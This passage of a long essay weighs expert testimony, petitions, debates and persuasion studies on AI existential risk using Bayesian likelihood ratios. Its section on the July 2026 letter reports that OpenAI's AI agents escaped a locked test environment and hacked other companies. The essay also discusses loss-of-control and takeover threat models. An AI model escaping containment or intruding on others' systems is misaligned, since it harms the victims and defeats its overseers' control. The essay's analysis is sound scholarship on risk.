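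| Most are alarmed | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Experts are divided | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| Most are unworried | 5% | 10% | 48% |

A reader who starts with a third of her confidence in each view, and then learns that experts are divided, ends up at about 33% for near-certain catastrophe, 43% for modest risk and 25% for negligible risk. The disagreement makes negligible risk less likely and modest risk more likely. It doesn't make the book's thesis of near-certain catastrophe more likely, because more experts would probably have recognized the danger if that thesis were true.

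Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that in a field this immature, even certain doom would not produce agreement. If the chance of general alarm in the first column falls to 10% and the chance of division rises to 85%, the probability of their thesis rises to 39%, but so does the probability of the moderate view. On these figures, they are right that expert disagreement is no reason to relax, but it is also no reason to prefer their thesis to a risk of 10%.

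The disagreement is also mostly among people who reject their thesis. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts the odds of AI killing everyone at more than 50%. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey said 10%. People at 10% and people at a little over 50% disagree about a great deal, but both groups reject near-certainty.

### How informed readers received it

The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, held that all that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. By that standard, several friendly reviews were less favourable than they sounded.

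The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came closest to full agreement. In his *Book Review* he wanted to add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise accepted the thesis, and he called the book the best long explanation of why everyone would die. Scott Alexander also recommended it, but was much less sure of the main premise. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* he described a split between MIRI and more moderate safety advocates, and said he thought both sides believed what they said. If he is right, MIRI's certainty is not a publicity tactic, though MIRI could still be overconfident.

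Mowshowitz collected other responses to the book in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought the first two of the book's three sections gave the best available introduction to the basic case for a general audience, but he said the book failed to address counterarguments he considers critical. The forecaster Peter Wildeford was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares and very optimistic about what AGI could bring, yet he called the book "a much-needed missing piece" because he thinks people are not worried enough. Both readers did roughly what Ngo had recommended in 2022, accepting that the danger is serious and forming their own views of how serious.

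Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) were among those who rejected the argument, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they open by saying that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the book being wrong, just as Yudkowsky and Soares have careers that depend on it being right. They mainly complain that the book offers almost no empirical evidence. A defender replied that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are far more capable, so it is silly to demand evidence of it now.

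That reply is reasonable, but it also limits what can count as evidence for doom. If good behaviour from today's systems is equally likely under near-certain doom and modest risk, then neither good nor bad behaviour helps us tell which view is right. If doom makes bad behaviour more likely, then good behaviour has to count as evidence against doom.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, began answering the book in a series on his blog. He has long held that people overestimate existential risks, a theme of *David Thorstad*, his interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, and he was the reviewer who put the probability of Carlsmith's scenario at 1 in 5 million. Anyone who knew that figure could have predicted that he would reject a near-certainty of doom. His specific objections may be good, and readers can judge them, but they learn little from the mere fact that he disagrees.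 Much the same is true of Mowshowitz's agreement.

A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, found the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. The reviewer also said that Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed stable since 2022 although much had changed in AI. That stability is only a weak sign that he no longer responds to evidence, because even a large change in the odds barely moves a probability near 100%. If someone at 99% learns something that halves his odds, he only drops to 98%.

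Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, objected to the common view that anything drawing attention to AI risk must be welcome. She thought it mattered whether Yudkowsky and Soares had the details right, because different stories about how AI might take over call for different research and policies. She also complained that they had barely revised their old argument after a decade of progress in deep learning. In Transformer's *Book Review*, the reviewer thought a clear warning about AI was much needed, but that the flaws in their book prevented it from being one. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer had looked forward to learning why so many eminent researchers had signed a public warning in 2023, and was disappointed.

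These last three reviews are more informative than the hostile ones because their writers wanted the book to be convincing. Englander valued concessions for the same reason. But a sympathetic critic may be objecting to the book's style or policies, so the reader has to check that the criticism is about the argument. All three reviewers still thought that AI might be very dangerous, so their criticism counts against the book's case for near-certainty but is little help in judging whether the risk is 5% or 30%.

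## Respected researchers on the minority side

A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had hoped the book would explain why so many eminent researchers signed a public warning in 2023. People often treat that warning as an argument in itself, saying the danger can't be a fantasy if someone like Geoffrey Hinton is worried. The argument's strength depends on how many people of his standing agree with him and on exactly what they agreed to.

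### Three endorsers or twenty

Suppose a field has 100 eminent members, and 20% of them would endorse an alarming claim if it were true, but 3% would if it were false. A reader hears that at least three of them endorse it. This is almost certain to happen if the claim is true, but there is also a 58% chance of it if the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.7. The reader would learn far more from the total number of endorsers.

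| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 100 endorses the claim | 1.05 |
| At least three do | 1.7 |
| Exactly three do | 0.000002 |
| Exactly nine do | 0.6 |
| Exactly ten do | 5 |
| Exactly 20 do | 6 billion |

Somebody who says "three famous scientists believe this" may be describing a field in which 20 believe it or one in which only those three do. The first would be overwhelming evidence for the claim and the second overwhelming evidence against it. (These extreme figures assume independent opinions. If shared training makes the 100 worth only about five independent people, one endorser in five has a ratio of about 3.)

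A lack of endorsers would be more informative than having a few. On these figures, a false claim would have fewer than three endorsers 42% of the time, while a true claim almost never would. So the main value of a few eminent supporters is to rebut the objection that no serious person believes the claim. XiXiDu could fairly raise that objection in 2010, but it no longer holds.

A list of signatories also gets longer as the organiser asks more people. At the same 3% rate, an organiser who asks 2,000 eminent people to sign a false claim will get about 60 signatures, when a dozen would be enough for a press release.

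### The sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading AI companies, also signed.

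Peter Norvig also signed. In 2010, a LessWrong critic had cited him as a decisive authority against the Singularity Institute. He may not have changed his mind by the time he signed, since someone can think AGI is decades away and still want people to prepare for it.

The sentence gives no probability of extinction, no date and no remedy, so a person who puts the risk at 1% could sign it without hesitation. The press release's headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had agreed only that both belong among the world's priorities.

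People who agree about the probability of a risk may still disagree about whether to sign a petition about it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio retells a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A petition would probably have attracted Szilard but not Fermi, even if both had accepted the 10% estimate.

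Two months before the one-sentence statement, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Bengio signed it, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), no executives of the major AI companies did. Executives of those companies did sign the later statement, which required nothing of them. Organisers can nearly always get more signatures by weakening the wording, so a long list of names partly reflects how little the text requires.

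### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize. All three helped create the neural-network methods behind today's AI systems, and for most of their careers none of them campaigned about AI risk.

In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google and had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Hamilton (2023) reports one of Hinton's reasons in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Hinton inferred that such systems might have a better way of learning than the brain.

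MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes two more reasons he gave at a conference that week. Many copies of one model can run at the same time, and each can immediately share what it learns with the others. He also expected that systems able to set their own subgoals would soon learn that having more control helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

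Bengio's account is more useful because he also explains what had failed to convince him. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger and understood the argument. But he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he kept believing that AI research was on a good course. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed by its performance, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, probably without any fundamentally new design. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

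Both men had mainly changed their minds about how capable AI would become, and Bengio also about how soon. They are about as expert as anybody on those questions. Their views on whether people would lose control of such systems drew largely on arguments that others had developed, which Bengio had only recently studied closely. A reader therefore has better reason to defer to them about the technology than about the chance of extinction.

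Their opinions were also not fully independent. Bengio credits Hinton with explaining, in a talk in Cambridge, why AI systems would go straight past the human level once they reached it.

### When a change of mind is stronger evidence

A long-held opinion mixes a person's starting assumptions with whatever he has learned since. A professor who has always put the risk at 10% may have started there and learned nothing. If he moves from 1% to 10%, his odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9, so he must have thought the new evidence was about 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Other people can infer from the change how strong the evidence looked to someone able to assess it.

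A researcher's change of mind is more informative if he can say which of his old reasons failed. Bengio could, because he had stayed calm in the belief that human-level AI was far away, and ChatGPT undermined that belief. He had also known the main argument for AI risk for years, so he wasn't just reacting to hearing it for the first time.

But readers saw ChatGPT too. If a reader has already raised her estimate of AI risk because of ChatGPT, and then treats Bengio's change of mind as entirely separate evidence, she is counting the same evidence twice. Bengio adds only his professional judgment of what ChatGPT's performance meant.

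She should also ask who reconsidered and remained unworried. Suppose 100 unworried researchers reconsidered the danger in 2023, and that 20 of them would have become worried if it were real and five if it were not. In either case, journalists could have found two famous researchers who had become worried, and they had little reason to report on those who had not.

### LeCun and the same evidence

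LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio but did not change his mind, and ignorance of neural networks cannot explain why. He has continued to argue that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate people.

The three prizewinners make a better sample than a list of signatories, because a committee chose them for reasons other than their views on AI risk, before this dispute became prominent. Suppose each had a 50% chance of becoming worried if the danger were serious and a 20% chance if it were not. Two worried and one unworried would then be about 3.9 times as likely if the danger were serious as if it were not (2.5 × 2.5 × 0.625). If Hinton and Bengio count as one opinion because they influenced each other, the ratio is about 1.6.

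In 2022 the same three experts were unworried. On these figures, that gives a ratio of about 0.24, which would have lowered a reader's estimate from 50% to 20%. Bengio's account suggests that his own lack of worry was very weak evidence. He writes that he had been "somehow looking the other way" on catastrophic outcomes. Converts can judge their former selves too harshly, but Karnofsky had suspected the same of AI researchers in general.

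Other critics object to what Bengio emphasises. According to Futurism, one journalist complained that he talked about deceptive AI years from now and ignored the fake videos already affecting public debate. That may be a fair criticism of his priorities, but it is no reason to think he is wrong about the later danger.

### The call for a prohibition in October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked for much more in its statement of 22 October 2025. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

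Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2025 call for a ban on AI superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon as signatories, and the Future of Life Institute lists the singer Kate Bush and the actor Stephen Fry. The Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. Its summary of prominent signatories does not include any of the three company heads who signed the 2023 statement.

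A singer is about equally likely to sign the statement whether or not people could control a superintelligent machine, so the signature is little or no evidence on that question. It is better evidence about public support, the statement's other condition. But the 65,000 signatures can't be converted into a percentage of people who agree, because no fixed group was asked to sign.

Signatories need not think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes the statement's introduction, which lists worries from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, so a person might sign mainly out of concern about jobs. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could also sign, because they think scientists should agree before anyone takes the chance. The statement puts the burden of proof on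 developers, and its signatures are better evidence that the signatories want it there than of how likely they think a disaster is.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer expects the policy to be adopted. In 2023 Hinton had said that stopping AI development might be rational, but that hoping for this was naive because companies and countries compete.

### "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026

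On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The statement, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces in full, warns of "a real risk" that AI research carried out by AI will speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

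The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

The letter says that society "may need the option to buy time", but it doesn't ask anybody to slow down now. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), doesn't reflect this. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that the workers wanted tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

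People with very different opinions could therefore sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed. His colleague Leo Gao described "a deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. Another OpenAI signatory, Vie McCoy, said she did not favour stopping. Nate Soares complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security incidents, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but he thought the organisers had intended this, and he approved. The ambiguity may have been good politics, but it makes the signatures harder to use as evidence, because a reader can't tell which of these beliefs a given signatory holds.

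For this letter, the number of signatories can be compared with a rough number of employees. Mowshowitz reproduces a count made on the day of publication, which took the employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Some of the 96% of these people who did not sign may still be worried. Many had probably not seen the letter yet, and not signing a letter is different from rejecting it. The count also covers every kind of job. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes a recruiter and an account executive among the researchers, and 267 of its 1,134 signatories are anonymous. Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, which is more relevant to what leading researchers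 think.

Employees can see how much research their companies' AI systems already do, and outsiders mostly can't. So if hundreds of employees think AI could soon automate AI research, that is better evidence than the same opinion from people who have only read about it.

### The September 2026 paper

Two months later Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and 18 others gave their reasons at length in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years. This could start a feedback loop in which better systems do more research and produce still better systems, so that years of progress happen in months or less.

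Whether the loop accelerates depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues summarise this in a number, r. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else limited it. But in two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty extends below 1. They also report mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process.

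Here, unlike in a petition, a reader can see which parts of the argument rest on data and which on assumptions. An economist who has never heard of Hinton could dispute the value of r, so the names matter less, as Yudkowsky's essay on argument and authority would suggest.

Chan and colleagues give no probability for an intelligence explosion or for extinction, and they mention extinction only as the most extreme outcome that losing control could lead to. They ask governments to require more information from AI companies, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion and prepare for its effects, but they don't ask for a ban. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) still lists their work as a working paper.

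The 22 names are also less surprising than they look, because at least ten of these people had already warned the public. Seven had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, Andrew Barto had signed the 2023 statement, and Pachocki and Clark had signed the July letter. Adding up the names on all these documents would count Hinton and Bengio repeatedly.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among a different group of specialists on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It adds that new data may not settle the disagreement, because people who disagree also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

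### Who gains from a warning

Goldman tests a speaker's interests by asking whether they would make a statement even if it were false. Suppose the head of a company benefits from calling AI dangerous, and would do so 60% of the time if it is and 50% if it is not. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises a reader's probability that AI is dangerous from 20% to 23%. Suppose an employee would lose by giving the same warning, and would give it 12% of the time if it is true and 2% if it is false. Her warning has a ratio of 6 and raises the reader's probability from 20% to 60%. Testimony against interest is stronger evidence because few people give it without a strong reason. Her silence would barely change the reader's estimate (a ratio of about 0.9), since most people in her position keep quiet either way.

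It is harder to tell who is speaking against their own interests on AI risk. The technology columnist Brian Merchant, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, argued in 2023 that for someone in Altman's position, doomsaying about AI's terrifying power "serves your marketing strategy". Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz suspected that such warnings were linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Similar calls had earlier won social media companies a say in the rules governments wrote.

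Both motives are plausible for company heads and are a good reason to bring the ratio for a chief executive's signature close to 1, but not below it, because a warning that serves the signer's interests can still be true. The motives don't explain why Bengio or Barto would sign, since they are professors and don't sell chatbots.

An executive's actions are better evidence than his signature when they set his company back. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. Marketing is a poor explanation for this, because a pause puts a company behind in a race. But OpenAI also had to reassure those it had hacked, which may be another reason for the pause.

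Hinton considered his own conflict of interest. In *MIT Technology Review* quotations reposted as *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*, he said he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and could not do so while Google paid him. He also thought his praise of Google would be more credible if he left. But his resignation was less of a sacrifice than many accounts suggest, since he was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

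Bengio had more to lose, since he was still building his career on the research he now questioned. He told TIME that it was like learning you had been building a bomb when you thought you were doing good. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he would really like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry. By 2026 he had founded LawZero, an organisation that works on safer AI, and was one of the best-known people in the world warning of the danger. Repeating the warning no longer goes against his interests the way changing his mind in 2023 did.

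The employees who signed in July 2026 are somewhere in between. Many probably own shares in companies that a slowdown would hurt. But Anthropic's staff were agreeing with their chief executive, who had also signed, so a signature from someone at Google or Meta may have taken more courage. The letter and the September paper also contain some claims that serve the companies' interests and some that go against them. When people at OpenAI and Anthropic say their systems may soon automate research, they are also telling investors what they want to hear. When Pachocki and Clark call for compulsory reporting and outside auditors, with the strictest rules for companies at the frontier, their statement deserves more weight because those rules would bind their own employers.

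Safety researchers have an interest in the danger being real, or at least in people believing it is. A 2023 version of *AI Risk Skepticism*, by Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, replies that safety research can't be a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and the researchers all lost their jobs. But the benefit to humanity doesn't remove the researchers' own interest in keeping their jobs.

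The sceptics have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on AI, and the Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta had signed its 2023 statement. Three years later, Meta's chief scientist and Dawn Song, its vice-president for AI research, both signed the July letter. Song had already signed the 2023 statement, when the Center described her as the most-cited scholar in computer security. So Meta went from having no leaders on the list to having two partly because someone who was already worried now worked there.

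### A report that records disagreement

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in 2026. *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* describes the project as a first attempt at something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments. Unlike the signatories of a petition, the report's contributors do not all agree. They include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI is likely to spread gradually like other technologies. The report states that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and describes the evidence on each side.

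Someone's name on the report is therefore no evidence that they are worried about AI risk. Readers learn more from the points that people with such different expectations were willing to publish together. One such point, which Chan and colleagues take from the report, is that using AI systems to reliably oversee other AI systems is still an unsolved problem. If Narayanan and Hinton can both accept that, it is safer to rely on than the claims in a petition. However, reports with many authors tend to be worded cautiously, and a contributor may not agree with every sentence.

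### Which claim the minority holds

Whether worried researchers are still a minority depends on which claim they are said to defend. The mean answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 18%, so at most 37% of respondents can have answered 50% or higher. A larger share would have raised the mean above 18% even if everyone else had answered zero.

| Claim | Support among AI researchers |
|---|---|
| The risk is too large to ignore (5% or more) | Majority of those surveyed |
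| The risk is at least 10% | About half |
| Catastrophe is at least as likely as not | Minority, at most 37% |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain (90% or more) | Minority, at most about 20% |
| Governments should prepare ways to slow AI down | Many prominent supporters, share unknown |
| Governments should prohibit superintelligence for now | Some prominent supporters, share unknown |

Hinton belongs to the majority on the first claim and to a minority on the third, since he has put the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. The surveys are better evidence for the first claim than his support is, so there is little reason to cite him for it. Citing him in support of the third raises the problem of the three endorsers again.

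Yann LeCun's opinion is weak evidence that the danger from AI is negligible. At least one eminent researcher would probably say so whether or not it was true, and most of the researchers surveyed don't.

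## Winning over an audience and being right

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio debated each other on 22 June 2023 in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

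### The vote at the Munk Debate

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (Karl von Wendt, 2023) reports a first result of 61% to 39%. A commenter on the post later copied the final tally, 64% to 36%, from the organisers' website. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as 3 points and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners because they gained votes.

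A side that starts with two thirds of the votes has more voters to lose than the other side. If 10% of the people on each side changed their minds at random, the supporters would lose 6.7 points, gain 3.3 and finish at about 64%, which was the announced result. The supporters' share could also fall to 64% without anyone changing their mind, if 57% of the opponents answered the email and only 50% of the supporters did.

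In a news item six days later, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3 points was the net change, so at least 3% switched. If, out of every 100 people, 36 supporters had turned against the motion and all 33 opponents had turned in favour, the totals would have been the same, but 69% would have changed their minds.

The audience also voted on a vague claim. By von Wendt's account, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun thought it as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Someone who put it at 1% could have voted either way. LeCun and Mitchell could both win votes against the motion, although at most one of them was right about whether superintelligent machines were possible in the foreseeable future. LeCun thought they were but expected people to keep them under control, while Mitchell thought they were not. Von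 Wendt speculated that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger had made LeCun seem moderate.

Von Wendt already feared AI and had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. A commenter on his post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the better points, but said he had moved towards Bengio anyway because the sceptics had told him only things he already knew and agreed with. This is sensible, since an argument a listener already knows should already be part of his estimate of the risk.

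### Which arguments move readers

Readers of a written argument have more time than a debate audience, and researchers can test written arguments separately. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, showed eight short introductions to AI safety to about 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at three leading conferences. Each researcher went through all eight in the same order and rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The most popular was "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and the least popular was Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI. Common complaints were that the materials were too philosophical, too speculative and short of empirical evidence.

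Commenters on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention the problem of aligning AI with human goals and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could agree with everything in them and remain unworried. Gates and Burns did not ask whether anybody changed their mind. They also left the authors' names on the materials. One commenter suspected that researchers call an idea "speculative" when it comes from somebody they don't respect, and he wanted the test repeated with the names swapped.

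Another commenter suggested starting with the least controversial points, so that researchers might later work out the alarming ones for themselves. This frightened a third commenter, who thought people should reject any argument that would be equally persuasive if it were false. The first replied that he would never say anything untrue, and that he would be happy for sceptics to use the same method on him. His reply clears him of dishonesty, but if both sides can use the method equally well, a researcher's change of mind may depend mainly on who reached her first.

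AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments on the American public. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll". It had about 570 participants in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument that AI is dangerous, and then estimated the probability again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

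The first round had the opposite result, with 21 people lowering their estimates, 7 raising them and 12 leaving them unchanged. Grace thinks this was because each argument in that round was followed by a short list of counterarguments, which she and Young later removed. So whether an argument for AI risk made people more or less worried seems to have depended on whether those counterarguments were included.

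In the main round, Grace and Young also included a decoy. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. The raters may have meant that they believed the claim about music. If so, people who call an argument compelling may not mean that it supports its conclusion.

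The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates, which Grace found interesting because people often cite experts when they warn the public. The argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. But respondents started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so most of them learned that experts were less worried than they were. Lowering their estimates was a reasonable response. A campaigner would consider the argument a failure, but people may have understood it better than any of the others.

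Soares had more success in person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk he gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on a conversation afterward in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 33% raised their estimates of the risk and 7% lowered them, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Newcomers may have been more likely to raise their estimates because they had the most to learn, or because they knew the fewest objections.

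In their joint study, Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, favouring the hypothesis that the event tended to push people upwards over the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the audience moved towards Soares's view, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

Campaigners who choose the message that works best may not mention extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests with 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. That ranking is useful for planning a campaign, but it doesn't show which of these harms is most likely.

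### What being convinced is worth

A listener who finds an argument convincing needs to know how often a false claim of the same kind would also have convinced him, because he might feel equally convinced whether that is common or rare. Suppose he gives a claim a 20% probability before hearing the case for it, and that 80% of true claims in this field convince him. If 60% of false claims also convince him, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, and being convinced should raise his probability only to 25%. If only 20% of false claims convince him, the ratio is 4, and his probability should rise to 50%.

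He can roughly estimate the second percentage by recalling surprising claims that once persuaded him and counting how many he still believes. He could also pick a subject he understands about as well as AI, read the best available case for something in it that he knows is false, and see how hard he finds it to answer.

In the essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", first posted in 2013, Scott Alexander recalled reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system. The books convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that a skilled writer could convince him of anything about ancient history, so he should accept what archaeologists believe regardless of how good an argument sounded. "Learned helplessness" is a psychological term for when animals stop trying to escape because trying has never worked.

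On the figures above, a poor judge loses little accuracy by following this policy. If 60% of false claims convince him, ignoring a convincing argument leaves his confidence in its claim at 20% when it should be 25%. A better judge, who is convinced by only 20% of false claims, would stay at 20% when he should be at 50%. Alexander did not recommend the policy for everything. He still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects and was wary mainly of carefully constructed arguments in fields he knew little about.

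AI risk is such a field for most readers, but those who distrust their own judgment can't defer to experts as easily as they can in ancient history. Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, while AI researchers have no comparable agreement about risk. A reader who ignores all arguments and adopts the researchers' median estimate still has to choose a survey, since the median was 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 10% in the 2024 one.

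### Evidence that an advocate has selected

Being convinced is worth less when the speaker could choose what the listener hears. Take the better judge again, whom a false claim convinces 20% of the time. Suppose an advocate can draft ten different cases for a claim and then present the one most likely to work on him. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one of the ten would convince him is

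1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

and if it is true, the chance is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.1, so he should move from 20% to 22% instead of 50%. He judges each case just as well as before, but he now sees only the winner. (The calculation assumes that the ten cases succeed or fail independently, which exaggerates the effect.)

An advocate can mislead an audience without saying anything false. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this problem in "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986), where the parties can withhold facts but cannot invent them. A listener who knows what an advocate could have shown him can treat silence as bad news. If an AI company could easily publish its test results and doesn't, the listener should suspect that they are not reassuring. A listener who doesn't know what to ask for is in a weaker position, but he may still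 learn the missing facts if somebody with opposing interests has a reason to supply them.

### Ten arguments for one conclusion

AI Impacts tested ten real arguments for existential risk from AI. If the arguments were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.3, their combined ratio would be nearly 14, which would raise a reader's probability of existential risk from 20% to 78%.

The ten arguments are not independent, though. One is that AI will be like a second, more capable species. Another is that highly competent AI agents will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and a third is that people will hand their decisions to AI because it makes better ones. All three fail if AI does not become much more capable than humans. If the ten are worth about four independent arguments, they raise the reader's probability from 20% to only 42%.

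Each additional independent route to a catastrophe raises the total risk, because any one of them would be enough. Ten such routes with a 2% chance each give a total risk of about 18%. A reader therefore has to work out whether the routes on a list are separate or the same route described in different ways.

A long list of reasons can also be a sign of rationalisation. Someone who has already decided that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, will go on finding reasons, and weak ones are easy to find. It is even more suspicious if the reasons change over the years while the conclusion stays the same. Garfinkel suspected something like this of Yudkowsky, whose early alarm was about nanotechnology. But people who give different reasons may all accept the same five arguments and differ only about which is best.

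One way to tell whether a person's confidence comes from his arguments is to see whether it drops when one of them fails. Suppose he puts the risk at 30%, partly because of an argument that doubled his odds. If he accepts that the argument is worthless, he should fall to about 18%. If he gives up one argument after another and stays at 30%, his confidence never came from those arguments. He may still have a good reason for it, such as trust in people who know more, but then a listener should assess that reason instead.

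### AI systems as persuaders

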